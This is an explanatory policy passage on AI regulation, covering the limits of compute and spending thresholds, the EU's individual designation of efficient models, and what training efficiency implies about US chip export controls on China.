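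New York's original $100 million spending test had a similar weakness to compute thresholds. Developers that train capable models with little compute also spend less, so they are the most likely to stay below a spending threshold. Counting all research compute instead of only final training runs would help, because final runs are a minority of the total, but outsiders can rarely check the total.

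### Designating individual models

The EU can also designate efficient models individually, without lowering the compute threshold for all models. The Commission may do this for a model below 1e25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

However, the developer's extra duties start only when the Commission informs it of the designation. By then, people may have downloaded an open model's weights many times, and neither the developer nor the Commission can recall those copies. The Commission could still require the developer to assess the risks and report incidents, and the developer can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation.

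The legal standard may also be too narrow. An efficient model several months behind the frontier might not be equivalent to the most advanced models, even if it is more capable than anything that existed when the EU passed the Act. The Commission could clarify which models qualify, but LexisNexis reports that the Commission gave work on the systemic-risk criteria a low priority for 2026. Compute thresholds give developers more certainty than designation, which works best as a correction to the thresholds rather than a replacement.

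### What efficiency says about export controls

US export controls limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, so they restrict physical compute rather than capability. DeepSeek's efficiency shows that the controls can't prevent every strong model, because a company with far less hardware than OpenAI can still do a training run that needs about 1,200 H100-class chips for 100 days.

This doesn't show that the controls have failed, because we don't know how capable Chinese models would have been without them. Kimi K3 scored 5.2 points lower than Claude Fable 5. If each additional point takes 25% more training compute, Moonshot would have needed about three times as much as it used for K3 to close that gap. If the controls kept Moonshot from using that much, they had a real effect, however efficiently Moonshot used the compute it had.

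*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, cites estimates that four American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers. Another estimate puts Chinese investment at $98 billion. As a rough comparison, if training compute differed by the same factors of roughly 4 to 9 and methods were equally good, Chinese models would be about 6 to 10 points behind American ones. The average gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026 was 8 points.

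The agreement might be a coincidence. Investment pays for much more than training, and Chinese companies might have invested less even without export controls. Followers also tend to lag, whatever their access to chips, because copying takes time. Luong leaves open whether China's emphasis on open models is a strategic choice or an adaptation to the chip shortage.

The compute ratios also don't measure some of the ways a chip shortage hurts a developer. A company might train one excellent model with little compute but test fewer ideas for the next one or turn users away.

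The MIT results suggest that the controls should matter most at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute. That conclusion depends partly on their uncertain figures for closed models, but the case for the controls requires only that Chinese developers would build better models with more chips, even if training compute doesn't determine capability exactly.

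Controls on training chips have less effect once a capable model is public. Luong argues that open models reduce the compute Chinese companies need to use AI in factories, logistics and robotics, and that this use generates data for further improvement. In this view, China could gain an economic advantage even if its best models stay several months behind. This argument is about the spread of AI through industry, so measuring the efficiency of a single training run cannot test it.
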